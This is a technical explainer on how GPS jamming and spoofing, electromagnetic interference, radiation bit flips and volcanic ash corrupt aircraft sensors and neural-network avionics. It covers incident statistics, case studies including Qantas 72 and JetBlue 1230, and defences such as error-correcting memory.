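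If the satellite receiver, the corrected inertial position and a tablet's moving map all put the aircraft in the same wrong place, they will outvote a correct position from ground radio beacons, just as iced probes can outvote a working one.

Some measurements don't depend on satellite signals, including pressure altitude, distance from radio beacons, and an inertial position that the software has not corrected with satellite data. A radio altimeter could also help show that the mountain is false, because a real mountain directly below and within range should return an echo. Radio altimeters have their own problems with interference, though.

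Developers can find errors shared by several inputs by tracing each input to its physical source. If testers inject a fault by falsifying the satellite position but leave the inertial position, wind and clock correct, the model can recognise the fault from the disagreement between inputs. In flight, spoofing may corrupt those other inputs too, so the test would be too easy. A realistic test changes every value derived from the satellite signal, with the appropriate delays.

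### What the incident figures count

IATA's recorded data, from a programme with more than 300 operators, show 28.1 GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. A flight can lose the signal several times, so the share of flights affected in 2025 could be below 5.7 percent. These rates do not include spoofing in which the receiver keeps computing a position, and IATA is developing a separate measure for that.

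Airline reports of interference have risen faster than recorded signal losses. According to IATA's announcement of its annual safety report (2026), jamming reports increased by 67 percent between 2023 and 2025 and spoofing reports by 193 percent. Recorded signal losses per flight rose by 43 percent over the same period. Crews' greater awareness of the problem may explain part of the difference. On its web page about interference, EASA passes on advice that airlines may leave out jamming that had no effect on safety but should report all spoofing. If airlines follow this advice, their reports to authorities will overstate the proportion of spoofing.

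Interference affects some regions far more than the average. It disrupted about 123,000 flights over the Baltic region in the first four months of 2025, according to TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace*, which draws on a report by the region's governments to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). In April, an average of 27.4 percent of the region's flights were affected. Latvia's air navigation service recorded 26 cases in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026). The service recorded 379 cases in the first four months of 2026, 5 percent fewer than in the same period of 2025.

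In April 2026, the tracking service GPSWise estimated that interference affected about 900 flights a day worldwide, Hunt reports. EASA listed 49 affected airspace regions for the 30 days to 25 November 2026. It identifies these regions mainly from the proportion of aircraft broadcasting poor position quality.

Europe-wide figures on interference can be misleading. *Flying blind* (European Policy Centre, 2025) reports that interference affects around 40 percent of European air traffic. *Dangerous & Costly to Airlines* (RNT Foundation, 2021) gives a similar EUROCONTROL figure of 38.5 percent, but this counts all traffic that crosses regions with regular, intermittent interference, so many of those flights may have had no problem.

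### Interference over the Netherlands

Interference disrupted satellite navigation over the Netherlands for about 20 minutes on the evening of 9 November 2026. Seven aircraft approaching Amsterdam Schiphol reported problems, and LVNL, the air traffic control service, said satellite-based approaches were disrupted. All seven landed safely with help from controllers. None of the reports attributes any part of the event to a learned model, so it is evidence only about the signals and the available backups.

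The number of aircraft affected is uncertain. UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) bases its count of about 80 on an analysis of aircraft tracking data, while IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) cites a GPSWise count of around 50. The counts may cover different areas or use different thresholds for poor signal quality. The tracking analysis also included Belgium, but the Belgian air navigation service said it received no reports of interference that day.

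LVNL considers deliberate jamming likely, and the Dutch authority for digital infrastructure was investigating. John Wiseman, who created the interference map GPSJAM, placed a possible source in the North Sea, 80 to 110 nautical miles north of the island of Texel, though he stressed that he could not establish the exact location. Six Russian-flagged ships were in the wider area, but nobody has shown that any of them was responsible.

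### Learned interference detectors

*Towards Simple Machine Learning Baselines for GNSS RFI Detection* (2025) tested a detector of radio-frequency interference (RFI) on recordings from aircraft in live jamming exercises. The Swiss air navigation provider Skyguide, the Swiss Air Force and the air-rescue service Rega collected the recordings, which show how jamming affected several GPS receivers. The detector was 91 percent accurate and outperformed deep-learning methods. It could also detect interference while the receiver could still compute a position. Methods that use ADS-B broadcasts often detect interference only when it is strong enough to block the signal or make the position much less accurate.

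Even with 91 percent accuracy, most of a detector's alarms can be false when interference is rare. Suppose 57 flights in 1,000 met interference, and a detector correctly classified 91 percent of the flights with interference and 91 percent of those without it. It would raise about 52 correct alarms and 85 false ones, so 62 percent of its alarms would be wrong. Accuracy could also differ with another receiver or a type of interference missing from the exercises.

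In *Achieving Generalization in Orchestrating GNSS Interference Monitoring Stations Through Pseudo-Labeling*, Heublein, Feigl and colleagues (2024) adapted a classifier from indoor recordings to monitoring stations along highways, with labels for less than 5 percent of the data. They used pseudo-labelling, in which the classifier labels some of the remaining samples itself and then trains on them. They decided which of these labels to trust by combining repeated, slightly randomised predictions with the votes of several networks.

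Heublein and colleagues report strong performance after this adaptation. The result is encouraging for ground stations, where developers can collect new recordings and update the classifier. A frozen model on an aircraft can't adapt to a new kind of interference in flight. With pseudo-labelling, the networks may also assign the same wrong label and then train on it.

### Why laboratory scores may not transfer

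In a laboratory, the receiver often stays in one place with a clear path to the transmitter. *Multimodal-to-Text Prompt Engineering in Large Language Models Using Feature Embeddings* (2025), which uses a language model to characterise interference, notes that an earlier classifier worked in such a setting. The paper's own approach adds multipath, in which reflected copies of a signal arrive slightly after the direct one. On an aircraft, the antenna also changes direction in every turn, and the wings or tail can block some satellites.

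Differences between receivers can make a jamming detector fail. Suppose healthy signals in the laboratory have a strength of 45 on the receiver's scale, and jamming lowers it to 38. A model might learn to raise an alarm below 41.5 and classify every laboratory recording correctly. If an aircraft has a longer antenna cable that reduces healthy signals to 40, the same model will raise an alarm throughout every normal flight.

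Measuring the change in signal strength from earlier in the flight would help, since jamming might lower it by 7 on both aircraft. EASA uses a similar safeguard in its regional analysis of ADS-B data, counting an aircraft as affected only if it broadcast good position quality for long enough beforehand.

A model trained to detect interference can fail on a type that was missing from its training data. If it was trained only on jamming, it may learn that interference makes signals weaker. Spoofing uses counterfeit signals, which can be stronger than real ones, so the model might treat it as an improvement in reception.

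Randomly splitting segments from one jamming exercise between training and testing can also inflate the score, as it did for drone radio signals. Developers would learn more by testing on receivers, places and types of interference left out of training, and by reporting a separate score for each.

### What other defences can detect

Learned detectors compete with several defences that use physics or cryptography:

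| Defence | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Learned detector | Weak jamming and complex signal patterns similar to its training data | Unfamiliar receivers, places or types of interference |
| Inertial cross-check | Sudden jumps and large position errors | Small or slowly growing errors within the inertial unit's normal drift |
| Signal authentication | Forged navigation messages | Jamming, and delayed copies of authentic signals |
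| Multi-antenna receiver | Counterfeit signals that all come from one direction | Sources in several directions, or signals distorted by reflections |

Comparing the satellite position with an inertial one can reveal a false signal, but only if the software has not already used that signal to correct the inertial position. If an uncorrected inertial unit drifts by up to two nautical miles per hour, its position could be off by four nautical miles after two hours. A 30-mile difference between the two positions would then clearly indicate a problem, but a three-mile difference could be ordinary drift. The comparison also cannot restore a satellite position lost to jamming.

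Authentication adds a digital signature to the navigation message so that a receiver can check who created it. Galileo offers this service, but RNT Foundation's *European Aviation Action Plan for GNSS Interference* (2026) states that GPS is the only satellite system authorised for commercial passenger aircraft. If so, airliners can't yet rely on Galileo's signatures. Even a valid signature doesn't prove that the signal came directly from the satellite.

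A receiver with two antennas can measure the direction of a signal from the small difference in its arrival at each. If the antennas are half a wavelength apart, about 9.5 centimetres for the main GPS signal, the phase difference is

Δφ = 180° × sin θ,

where θ is the angle between the incoming signal and a line at right angles to the pair. Signals from satellites at 30° and −45° would have phase differences of 90° and −127°. Counterfeits of both satellites from a single transmitter would have the same phase difference, which real satellites in different parts of the sky would not. With more antennas, a receiver can also suppress signals from a few chosen directions and so resist some jamming. The cost is extra equipment on the aircraft and more work to certify it.

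Receivers that use several frequencies and satellite systems can keep working when interference affects only some of them. IATA cautions that these receivers still need to be evaluated against interference across the whole satellite navigation band. EASA recommends that authorities keep ground-based radio aids in operation. Many of the procedures that crews already use rely on these aids as the alternative to satellite-based approaches.

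A learned detector seems most useful as an additional warning, especially for weak jamming that leaves the position plausible. It has no clear advantage over an inertial cross-check for detecting large jumps in position, and unlike a multi-antenna receiver, it may have no direct information about where a signal came from. Combining the methods would help most if the learned detector did not depend on the same corrupted inputs as the others.

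### False tracks in training data

Researchers use ADS-B records to train models that predict flight paths, estimate arrival times and identify unusual flights. During spoofing, the records contain the positions the aircraft broadcast, even if the aircraft were somewhere else.

A few false positions can dominate training. Suppose a model predicts where an aircraft will be in one minute, with a typical error of 0.5 nautical miles. In 1 percent of the training examples, the recorded answer is wrong by 60 miles. If training minimises the average squared error, that average is roughly

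0.99 × 0.5² + 0.01 × 60² ≈ 36.25.

The false examples contribute 36 of the 36.25 in squared error, or more than 99 percent. Training may therefore make the model worse on real flights to reduce its error on impossible ones. Using absolute errors instead would still leave the false examples with about 55 percent of the total. If the test set also contained false tracks, a model would score worse on them for predicting the aircraft's true position.

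If spoofing often makes aircraft appear to jump to the same false location, an anomaly detector may learn to treat those jumps as normal. No published study appears to have measured how much false tracks harm models trained on these records.

Filtering can remove some corrupted position reports. ADS-B messages include a position-quality value from 0 to 11, and EASA treats 7 as the boundary between good and bad when it looks for jamming. But a spoofed receiver may report high quality for a false position, so EASA also looks for physically impossible speeds, such as the 3,600 knots needed to move 60 nautical miles in one minute. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026) describes a three-stage search for abrupt inconsistencies in reported positions and suggests using independent satellite-signal monitors to confirm when an event occurred.

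A false track that drifts gradually from the true one can pass a speed check. If it makes an aircraft flying at 480 knots appear to fly at 510, the reported position will be wrong by 10 nautical miles after 20 minutes, without any impossible movement. Ground stations can calculate where a broadcast came from by comparing when it reaches each of them. This requires accurate clocks, and EASA warns that interference can also disturb ground equipment that takes its time from satellites.

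Deleting every suspect flight would create a new gap in the data, as deleting incomplete recordings does. In the Baltic region in April 2025, deleting them could have removed more than a quarter of the traffic. Developers could instead keep the affected flights, mark the doubtful positions, and, where available, use independent radar or ground-station positions as the correct answers.

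## What do electrical interference and radiation do to avionics and neural networks?

Jamming reaches a satellite receiver through its antenna, but unwanted energy can also enter an aircraft's electronics in other ways. Radio waves and lightning can induce voltages in cables and circuits. A transmitter on or near a radio altimeter's frequencies can disturb its height measurement. Energetic particles can change a number stored in a chip, which engineers call a single-event upset. Radiation causes these upsets, not electromagnetic interference, and a metal case that keeps out radio waves does little to stop the neutrons that cause many of them. All three mechanisms can leave a computer with a wrong number that looks valid.

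### Interference in cables and circuits

A changing magnetic field induces a voltage in any loop of wire it passes through. If the field is uniform across the loop and at right angles to it, the size of the voltage is

V = A × dB/dt,

where A is the area of the loop and dB/dt is the rate at which the field changes. Suppose lightning current flows through a long conductor one metre from a small loop of 0.01 square metres and rises by 100,000 amperes in a microsecond. The field at the loop changes by about 20,000 tesla per second and induces 200 volts, perhaps in a circuit that works at five. An airliner's metal skin carries most of the current and shields the wiring inside, so the real voltage is normally much lower.

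Electrical interference affects analog and digital signals differently. If one volt on an analog wire represents 10 degrees of angle of attack, an induced 0.2 volts adds 2 degrees to the reading. On a digital link, interference can flip bits in a message. Many avionics links add a parity bit to each message so that the total number of ones is odd. One flipped bit makes the total even, so the receiver can detect the error, but two flipped bits make the total odd again and pass the check.

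Interference mostly affects the connections between chips, and its effects are hard to predict or reproduce, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on Qantas flight 72, *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011). In laboratory experiments on other equipment, radio energy has changed the brightness of pixels in a camera image and corrupted the motion readings sent to a small drone's flight controller. Consumer devices have much less shielding than airliner equipment, so these experiments show possible faults, but not how often they would occur on an airliner.

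### What the equipment tests check

Manufacturers test equipment against DO-160, an industry standard that Europe publishes as ED-14. It covers temperature, vibration and moisture as well as radio energy, voltages induced by lightning, and the equipment's own emissions. Under DO-160C, the 1980s-era version, the inertial unit on the Qantas aircraft had to withstand currents of 150 milliamperes in the wiring at frequencies from 10 kilohertz to 400 megahertz, and a field of 100 volts per metre from 400 megahertz to 18 gigahertz.

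Separate rules cover high-intensity radiated fields (HIRF) from powerful transmitters such as radars and broadcasting stations. For large aeroplanes, the rules are section 25.1317 in the United States and CS 25.1317 in Europe. If losing a function would prevent continued safe flight and landing, the applicant must show that specified fields do not adversely affect it and that the system recovers automatically. Less critical functions have less strict requirements.

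These tests can expose equipment to much stronger interference than it encounters in flight. A naval station 170 kilometres from the Qantas aircraft was transmitting at about one megawatt. The ATSB estimated that the field at the aircraft was 0.059 volts per metre, equivalent to a cable current of 0.0059 milliamperes. The test current was about 25,000 times higher.

Equipment can pass an interference test even if some disturbance gets through, as long as its errors stay within permitted limits. A camera might pass with faint stripes across its picture because a person can still see the runway clearly. But a neural network trained on clean images might misplace the runway's corners, because the striped image would be an out-of-distribution input even though the camera met its specification.

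The network's response also depends on the scene. A laboratory that shows the camera one test picture while sweeping through the radio frequencies learns little about how the network would respond to the same stripes over a wet runway at night. Engineers could record the remaining disturbances, add them to many different images and measure the network's error on each. They would also have to consider older aircraft, where corroded connectors or damaged cable shields might let in more energy than the new equipment did in the laboratory.

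### False heights from a radio altimeter

A radio altimeter can't simply block radio energy, because it has to receive the weak echo of its own signal. Its band runs from 4.2 to 4.4 gigahertz. Many altimeters steadily change the frequency they transmit and compare it with the frequency of the returning echo. For an aircraft at height h, the difference is

f = 2hS/c,

where S is the rate at which the transmitted frequency changes and c is the speed of light. If S is 20 gigahertz per second, a height of 300 metres produces a difference of 40 kilohertz. If interference creates a stronger signal at 20 kilohertz and the altimeter accepts it as the echo, it will report 150 metres. Broader noise might instead hide the echo and leave the altimeter without a reading.

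A transmitter can interfere with a radio altimeter by sending some energy within the altimeter's band or by overloading its receiver from a neighbouring band. American mobile networks began using frequencies between 3.7 and 3.98 gigahertz in January 2022. The FAA restricted some landings that depended on radio altimeters, and later required airlines to fit filters or altimeters that better resist interference. These measures were precautions against possible interference and did not follow a series of accidents.

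A false height reading contributed to the crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 near Amsterdam in 2009. At about 2,000 feet, one of the Boeing 737's radio altimeters read −8 feet. The automatic throttle reduced thrust to idle, as it would just before touchdown. The crew noticed the falling speed too late, and nine people died. Investigators did not attribute the false reading to radio interference, and the throttle used conventional software.

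A learned landing function could make a similar mistake, because a height reading near zero is normal on the runway. The model or a separate monitor would detect such a large error if it compared the reading with pressure altitude and the airport's elevation.

### How particles flip bits

Cosmic rays strike the upper atmosphere and produce showers of other particles, including neutrons. ATSB gives a typical figure of 5,600 high-energy neutrons per square centimetre per hour at 40,000 feet and 45 degrees latitude, about 300 times the flux on the ground. Most neutrons pass through a chip without effect, but if one hits a nucleus in the silicon, the collision can release enough electric charge to turn a stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse.

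Many upsets are harmless because the computer soon overwrites the affected value. An upset in a program's instructions can have much wider effects, such as freezing the computer or making its calculations unpredictable. The ATSB notes that the A330's original certification had no specific requirements for resistance to single-event effects. The aircraft's designers relied on general protections against faults, such as redundant computers and voting. The first part of an international specification on atmospheric radiation in avionics appeared in 2006.

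### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending brief false values, or spikes. The other two worked normally. Each unit combines air data processing with an inertial unit. The aircraft's flight-control computers ran conventional software rather than a learned model.

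The median of the three angle-of-attack values would have excluded the spikes. Airbus had the computers average sensors 1 and 2 instead, because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft. If air met the nose from one side, those two sensors could be wrong in the same way, and the median would be one of their values rather than the left sensor's.

They also compared each value with the median, 25 times a second. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much, they held the last valid average for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. After the 1.2 seconds, however, they accepted the next average without comparing the sensors or limiting how far the value could jump.

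Airbus reconstructed the first pitch-down in a simulator:

| Time from first spike | Values from units 1 and 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Spike from unit 1; 2.3° from unit 2 | Last valid value, 2.3° |
| Before 1 second | Both normal again | Still 2.3° |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° and 2.3° | About 26° |
| About 1.6 seconds | Both normal again | Falling gradually from 26° |

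The first spike was too short for the computers to reject the unit, and the second was present just as they resumed using its data. At 26 degrees, the stall protection commanded 4 degrees of nose-down elevator, and a function that counteracts a nose-up tendency at high speed commanded another 6. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but his input had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet before returning to its altitude.

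A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. Airbus needed at least four spikes to reproduce it. This time the stall protection stopped working during the event, which left only 6 degrees of nose-down elevator, and the aircraft lost 400 feet. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. The crew diverted to Learmonth.

Each flight-control computer had two channels that performed the same calculations and compared the results. Separate teams had written the two channels' software from the same specification. Both channels received the false angles and followed the same logic, so neither prevented the dive. The channels read the data at slightly different moments, and the resulting disagreement removed one computer from elevator control, but only after the pitch-down had begun.

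The ATSB concluded that the faulty unit's processor had probably attached the label for one quantity to the value of another. The unit could then send out a correct altitude, for example, labelled as an angle of attack and marked valid. Its self-tests did not check for this kind of error.

The investigators could not establish what triggered the fault. They considered software errors, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference unlikely. They exposed the unit to interference in a laboratory and flew the aircraft over the naval station without reproducing the fault. Two of the three known cases involved the same unit, out of about 8,000 in service, which suggests a hardware weakness that some rare event exposed. The processor's memory had no error correction, so a particle strike was possible, but the ATSB concluded in its final report that it had too little evidence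 to decide. *Single Event Upset*, an article by the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, wrongly states that the ATSB thought a particle strike extremely unlikely.

The logic had caused one such event in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That was within the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for a hazardous condition, the class the ATSB considered appropriate. Airbus traced the problem to a step in the algorithm and redesigned it. A neural network that retains recent readings could have a similar weakness at some other spacing between spikes, but engineers would have no equivalent step to read and correct. They would have to search for the weakness by injecting spikes of many sizes, lengths and spacings, then retrain the network and repeat the search.

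### JetBlue flight 1230 and the Airbus fleet action

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air, with the autopilot engaged. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the event lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred as control switched between the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). The ELACs ran conventional software. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries.

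Mechanics replaced ELAC 2 after the flight, according to the airline's defect report in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. Investigators later examined both computers at their manufacturer, Thales. They found no physical damage, according to Wise (2026) in *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall*.

Airbus announced on 28 November that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data needed by the flight controls (Kammel and Philip, 2025, *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*). About 6,000 aircraft potentially needed a fix, and the European and American authorities issued emergency orders the same day. According to Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*, mechanics could restore an earlier software version in around two hours on about two-thirds of the affected aircraft, while hundreds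 might need new hardware. Thales said the computer met Airbus's specifications and that Thales was not responsible for the software in question. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for a fix.

The solar explanation is doubtful. SIDC notes that no solar proton event was in progress on 30 October and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. Visual Approach's *A320 groundings there was no solar flare* describes solar radiation in that period as abnormally quiet. Two weeks later, a solar storm raised radiation doses at cruising altitude to nearly ten times normal, and Visual Approach knew of no pitch-down caused by an ELAC. The lack of known pitch-downs is weak evidence against a particle strike, because a particle would have to hit a particular part of the memory at the wrong moment to cause one.

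Wise reports that Airbus reached the particle explanation by ruling out other causes. A flipped bit leaves no physical trace once the computer overwrites it, so examining the ELAC afterwards could not confirm the explanation. The investigators' preliminary report, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), lists the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. Wise wrote in August 2026 that the final report was still to come.

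The evidence for a weakness in the software is stronger than the evidence that a particular particle caused the corruption. Wise reports that the software version on the aircraft failed to catch the corrupted value before it moved the elevator, and that Airbus fixed most aircraft by restoring the previous version. That fix would make sense whether the corruption came from a particle from the sun, a particle from a distant star or something else.

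### One flipped bit in a neural network

A neural network's weights are also numbers in memory. In the common 32-bit format, one bit s stores the sign, eight bits store an exponent e, and 23 bits store a fraction m. For ordinary values, the weight is

w = (−1)ˢ × (1 + m) × 2^(e − 127).

A weight of 0.5 has s = 0, m = 0 and e = 126. Changing one bit can have very different effects:

| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
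|---|---|
| 31 (sign) | −0.5 |
| 30 (highest exponent bit) | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 29 (next exponent bit) | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 23 (lowest exponent bit) | 1.0 |
| 22 (highest fraction bit) | 0.75 |
| 0 (lowest fraction bit) | 0.50000006 |

If bit 30 flips and the weight's input is 0.3, the product is about 5 × 10³⁷, which is far larger than any ordinary number added to it. Later multiplications may exceed the largest number the format can hold. If the input is zero, the faulty weight has no effect, so a damaged network could work on one runway image and fail on the next.

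A bit flip in an 8-bit integer weight can make the network's result wrong, but it cannot make the weight extremely large, because every possible value lies within a fixed range. Suppose the weight is stored as a whole number from −128 to 127, which the network multiplies by 1/128. A weight of 0.5 is then stored as 64. Flipping the highest bit changes the weight to −0.5, flipping the next changes it to 0, and flipping the lowest changes it to about 0.508.

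A flipped bit in a neural network's stored weights lasts longer than most corrupted sensor readings. Sensors replace their readings many times a second, but a frozen network uses the same weights for every image. The error can therefore affect every output until the computer corrects it or reloads the network.

SIDC cites an estimate that the November 2025 storm could have caused about 60 memory errors per gigabyte per hour at its peak. A network with 10 million 32-bit weights occupies 0.04 gigabytes, so that rate would flip about 2.4 of its bits per hour. Since one in 32 of those bits is a bit 30, a flip would hit bit 30 of some weight about every 13 hours. If the normal error rate were ten times lower, like the normal radiation dose, the interval would be about 130 hours.

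These figures are rough, because memory chips differ greatly in sensitivity and not every such flip would cause a dangerous output. But one event in 130 hours is so far above the limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion hours, that a critical network could not rely on unprotected memory. Conventional flight software needs protection from these flips too.

### What fault-injection studies found

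Researchers usually measure these effects by deliberately flipping bits. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), a study of electromagnetic pulses on a small neural-network processor, cites earlier work in which single flips in the most significant bits of the weights made a network's output nearly random. According to the study, fault rates from reprogrammable chips do not translate directly to packaged processors like the one it examined.

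As faults increase, a network's accuracy falls only until its output is effectively random. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) raised the fault rate to this point, where accuracy stopped changing. For a classifier with ten equally common categories, this would mean an accuracy of about 10 percent. An average over many faults can hide the danger of one particular bit flip, and a safety assessment has to include the worst cases.

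Test results also depend on which bits are flipped. *AFarePart* (2025) flipped the least significant bits of 8-bit weights. Its stated reason was that these faults are more common in low-power devices and add up over time. That may suit errors caused by low voltage, but a neutron is no more likely to flip the least significant bit than any other, so the same test would probably underestimate the effect of radiation.

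### Range limits, error correction and duplicate computation

Range limits are the simplest protection. If every weight in a layer was between −2 and 2 after training, software can replace a corrupted value such as 1.7 × 10³⁸ with zero. For a weight that should have been 0.5, this reduces the error to 0.5. Designers can limit intermediate results in the same way. But a flip from 0.5 to −0.5 stays inside the limits, just as some false sensor readings pass a range check. Range limits therefore help much more with 32-bit weights than with 8-bit ones, whose errors are already bounded.

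Error-correcting memory stores extra bits computed from the data. The code in *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* corrects any single flipped bit in a protected group of bits and detects any two. One particle can sometimes flip several neighbouring bits, so chip designers often spread the bits of each group across the memory.

*SANAI* (2026), a study of protection against deliberate bit flips, stores check bits inside the network's weights. One of its designs adds 14 of them to every 112 bits of data and puts them in the weights' lowest bits, where they do the least harm. In tests of 10,000 random blocks at each fault level, the error-correcting version repaired every case with one or two flips. More than two flips can exceed the code's capacity and cause a wrong correction.

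A second *SANAI* design detects bit flips according to how much they change an 8-bit weight. It caught every flip in bit 6 and half of those in bit 5. It missed most flips in the lowest bits, but these barely affected accuracy. It also appears to miss flips in the sign bit, which change the weight most, and a detection rate averaged over all bits would hide this. One alternative setting raised sign-bit detection to only about 21 percent. Another fixed the problem but halved detection in bits 5 and 6.

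The weights of a certified network do not change in flight, so a computer can also check them regularly against a stored checksum. The Qantas inertial unit checked its program memory this way. A checksum cannot protect the network's intermediate results, which change with every image. Interference or a particle can corrupt these results even when the weights are correct.

Two processors can catch such errors by running the network on the same image and comparing the results. With three, the system can take the majority answer and continue. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) describes a way to save memory by storing three copies of only the most important weights. A network with 40 megabytes of weights would need 120 megabytes for three full copies, but only 48 for three copies of the most important 10 percent and one copy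 of the rest. The remaining weights would be unprotected, and the ranking of importance might not hold for a rare kind of image.

Duplicate computation does not help if the error is already in the input, because every copy of the network will give the same wrong answer.

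## What does volcanic ash do to aircraft sensors, and how well do learned detectors find it?

Volcanic ash can corrupt several of a model's inputs at once and also stop the engines. It consists of rock and glass particles up to 2 millimetres across, and the finest can stay in the air for weeks. *Dust in the Wind* (Brotak, 2017) explains that a dense ash cloud can block pitot and static probes, scratch cockpit windows until pilots can hardly see through them, and make electronic equipment fail. Probe heaters melt ice but don't remove ash, so any false airspeed readings may continue after the aircraft leaves the cloud.

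A learned landing function might use camera images and air data to check each other. An ash encounter could frost the camera's window and cause the probes to give a false airspeed, so neither source could reliably check the other.

Ash damages the engines because their hottest parts melt the glass in it. The molten glass solidifies further along, narrows the air passages and disturbs the airflow until the compressor stalls. Adding thrust raises the temperature and makes this worse, so an automatic function that climbed out of the cloud at full power would increase the damage.

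### Three encounters

The following encounters, none of which involved a learned model, are evidence of what ash does to an aircraft and how little warning a crew may get.

In June 1982, British Airways flight 9, a Boeing 747, flew at night into ash from Mount Galunggung in Indonesia. All four engines stopped. The crew glided out of the ash, restarted the engines and landed in Jakarta. The ash had scoured the windscreen so badly that they could barely see the runway.

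On 15 December 1989, KLM flight 867, a new Boeing 747 with 245 people on board, was descending towards Anchorage when it entered an ash cloud from Mount Redoubt, about 150 miles away. The ash looked like an ordinary dark cloud. As Brotak recounts, sulphurous smoke filled the cockpit and the crew added power to climb. Within 15 seconds the engines began to fail, one after another, and so did the standby electrical system. The aircraft lost more than 10,000 feet before the glass formed from melted ash inside the engines cooled, became brittle and broke off enough for the crew to restart them. Repairs cost $80 million. American investigators listed the lack of information about the ash cloud as a factor.

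NASA's DC-8 research aircraft met much thinner ash in February 2000, more than a day after the Icelandic volcano Hekla began to erupt. The crew had planned a route north of the forecast ash. They saw no cloud in the dark, and the engine readings stayed normal. Only the scientific instruments detected the ash, for about seven minutes. A first inspection found nothing obviously wrong, but a later inspection inside the engines found that cooling passages in the turbine blades were blocked, and NASA had all four engines overhauled.

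An analyst with only the ordinary flight recording would probably have labeled the DC-8 flight normal, even though it damaged the aircraft. A model trained on that label would have learned to classify similar flights as normal.

### Why weather radar does not show ash

Weather radar is designed to find rain. It uses a wavelength of about 3 centimetres, and for particles much smaller than that, the echo from each one grows with the sixth power of its diameter D. A given mass of material contains a number of particles proportional to 1/D³, so the total echo is proportional to

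D⁶ × 1/D³ = D³.

A gram of ash particles 0.01 millimetres across would therefore return about a millionth as much radar energy as a gram of raindrops 1 millimetre across, ignoring smaller differences between rock and water. An ash cloud also usually contains much less material per cubic metre than heavy rain. Ground radars can detect coarse ash in a dense plume near a volcano, but an airliner's radar may show clear sky where there is ash that can stop the aircraft's engines.

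Crews cannot reliably avoid ash by sight, because they may be unable to see hazardous concentrations, according to Piontek and colleagues (2021) in *The New Volcanic Ash Satellite Retrieval VACOS Using MSG/SEVIRI*. They also note that aircraft have had ash incidents more than 1,000 kilometres from the volcano.

### How few encounters a model could learn from

A model on board could in principle learn to recognise ash from its effects, such as disagreeing airspeeds together with rising engine temperatures. It would have very few examples. The US Geological Survey (USGS) compiled 129 reported incidents between 1953 and 2009:

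| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Confirmed ash, with an engine shutdown in flight | 9 |
| Confirmed ash, with other significant or severe damage | 17 |
| Confirmed ash, with lighter damage | 53 |
| Confirmed ash, without reported damage | 15 |
| Suspected ash or volcanic gas, with little effect | 20 |
| Too little information to judge | 15 |

The 79 damaging encounters span more than half a century and many types of aircraft and engine. If developers kept a fifth of them for testing, they would have about 16 test cases, of which perhaps two would involve an engine shutdown. Many of the older flights have no detailed digital recording. The list is probably least complete for thin ash, because crews may fly through it without noticing and so not report it.

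Satellite images offer far more data, because one image of an eruption can contain thousands of ash pixels. But those pixels share the same volcano, the same type of ash and much the same weather, so the number of separate eruptions matters more than the number of pixels, as with the bearings and radio recordings discussed earlier. Piontek and colleagues point out that developers had trained earlier networks on images of only one, two or seven eruptions.

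### Finding ash in infrared images

Satellites can detect ash by day and night by measuring heat radiation. Instruments convert this radiation into a brightness temperature, the temperature at which a perfect emitter would give off the same amount. The standard method compares brightness temperatures at two infrared wavelengths, near 11 and 12 micrometres. Ash absorbs more strongly at 11 micrometres, while water and ice absorb more strongly at 12.

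A cloud absorbs a share ε of the radiation from the warm surface below and replaces it with weaker radiation of its own. If the surface has temperature Tₛ and the cloud T_c, the brightness temperature is roughly

BT = Tₛ − ε(Tₛ − T_c).

The following examples use this formula with a surface at 285 kelvin (12°C) and illustrative values of ε:

| Cloud | ε at 11 µm | ε at 12 µm | BT at 11 µm | BT at 12 µm | Difference |
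|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin, high ash at 235 K | 0.30 | 0.24 | 270 K | 273 K | −3 K |
| Thin, high ice cloud at 235 K | 0.24 | 0.30 | 273 K | 270 K | +3 K |
| Thick, high ash at 235 K | 1.00 | 1.00 | 235 K | 235 K | 0 K |
| Thin, low ash at 277 K | 0.30 | 0.24 | 282.6 K | 283.1 K | −0.5 K |

A negative difference therefore suggests ash, but the signal disappears when the cloud is so thick that no radiation from below gets through. As a result, the densest ash, close to the volcano, can be harder to identify by this method than a thinner cloud further away. The signal is also weak when the ash is low and almost as warm as the surface.

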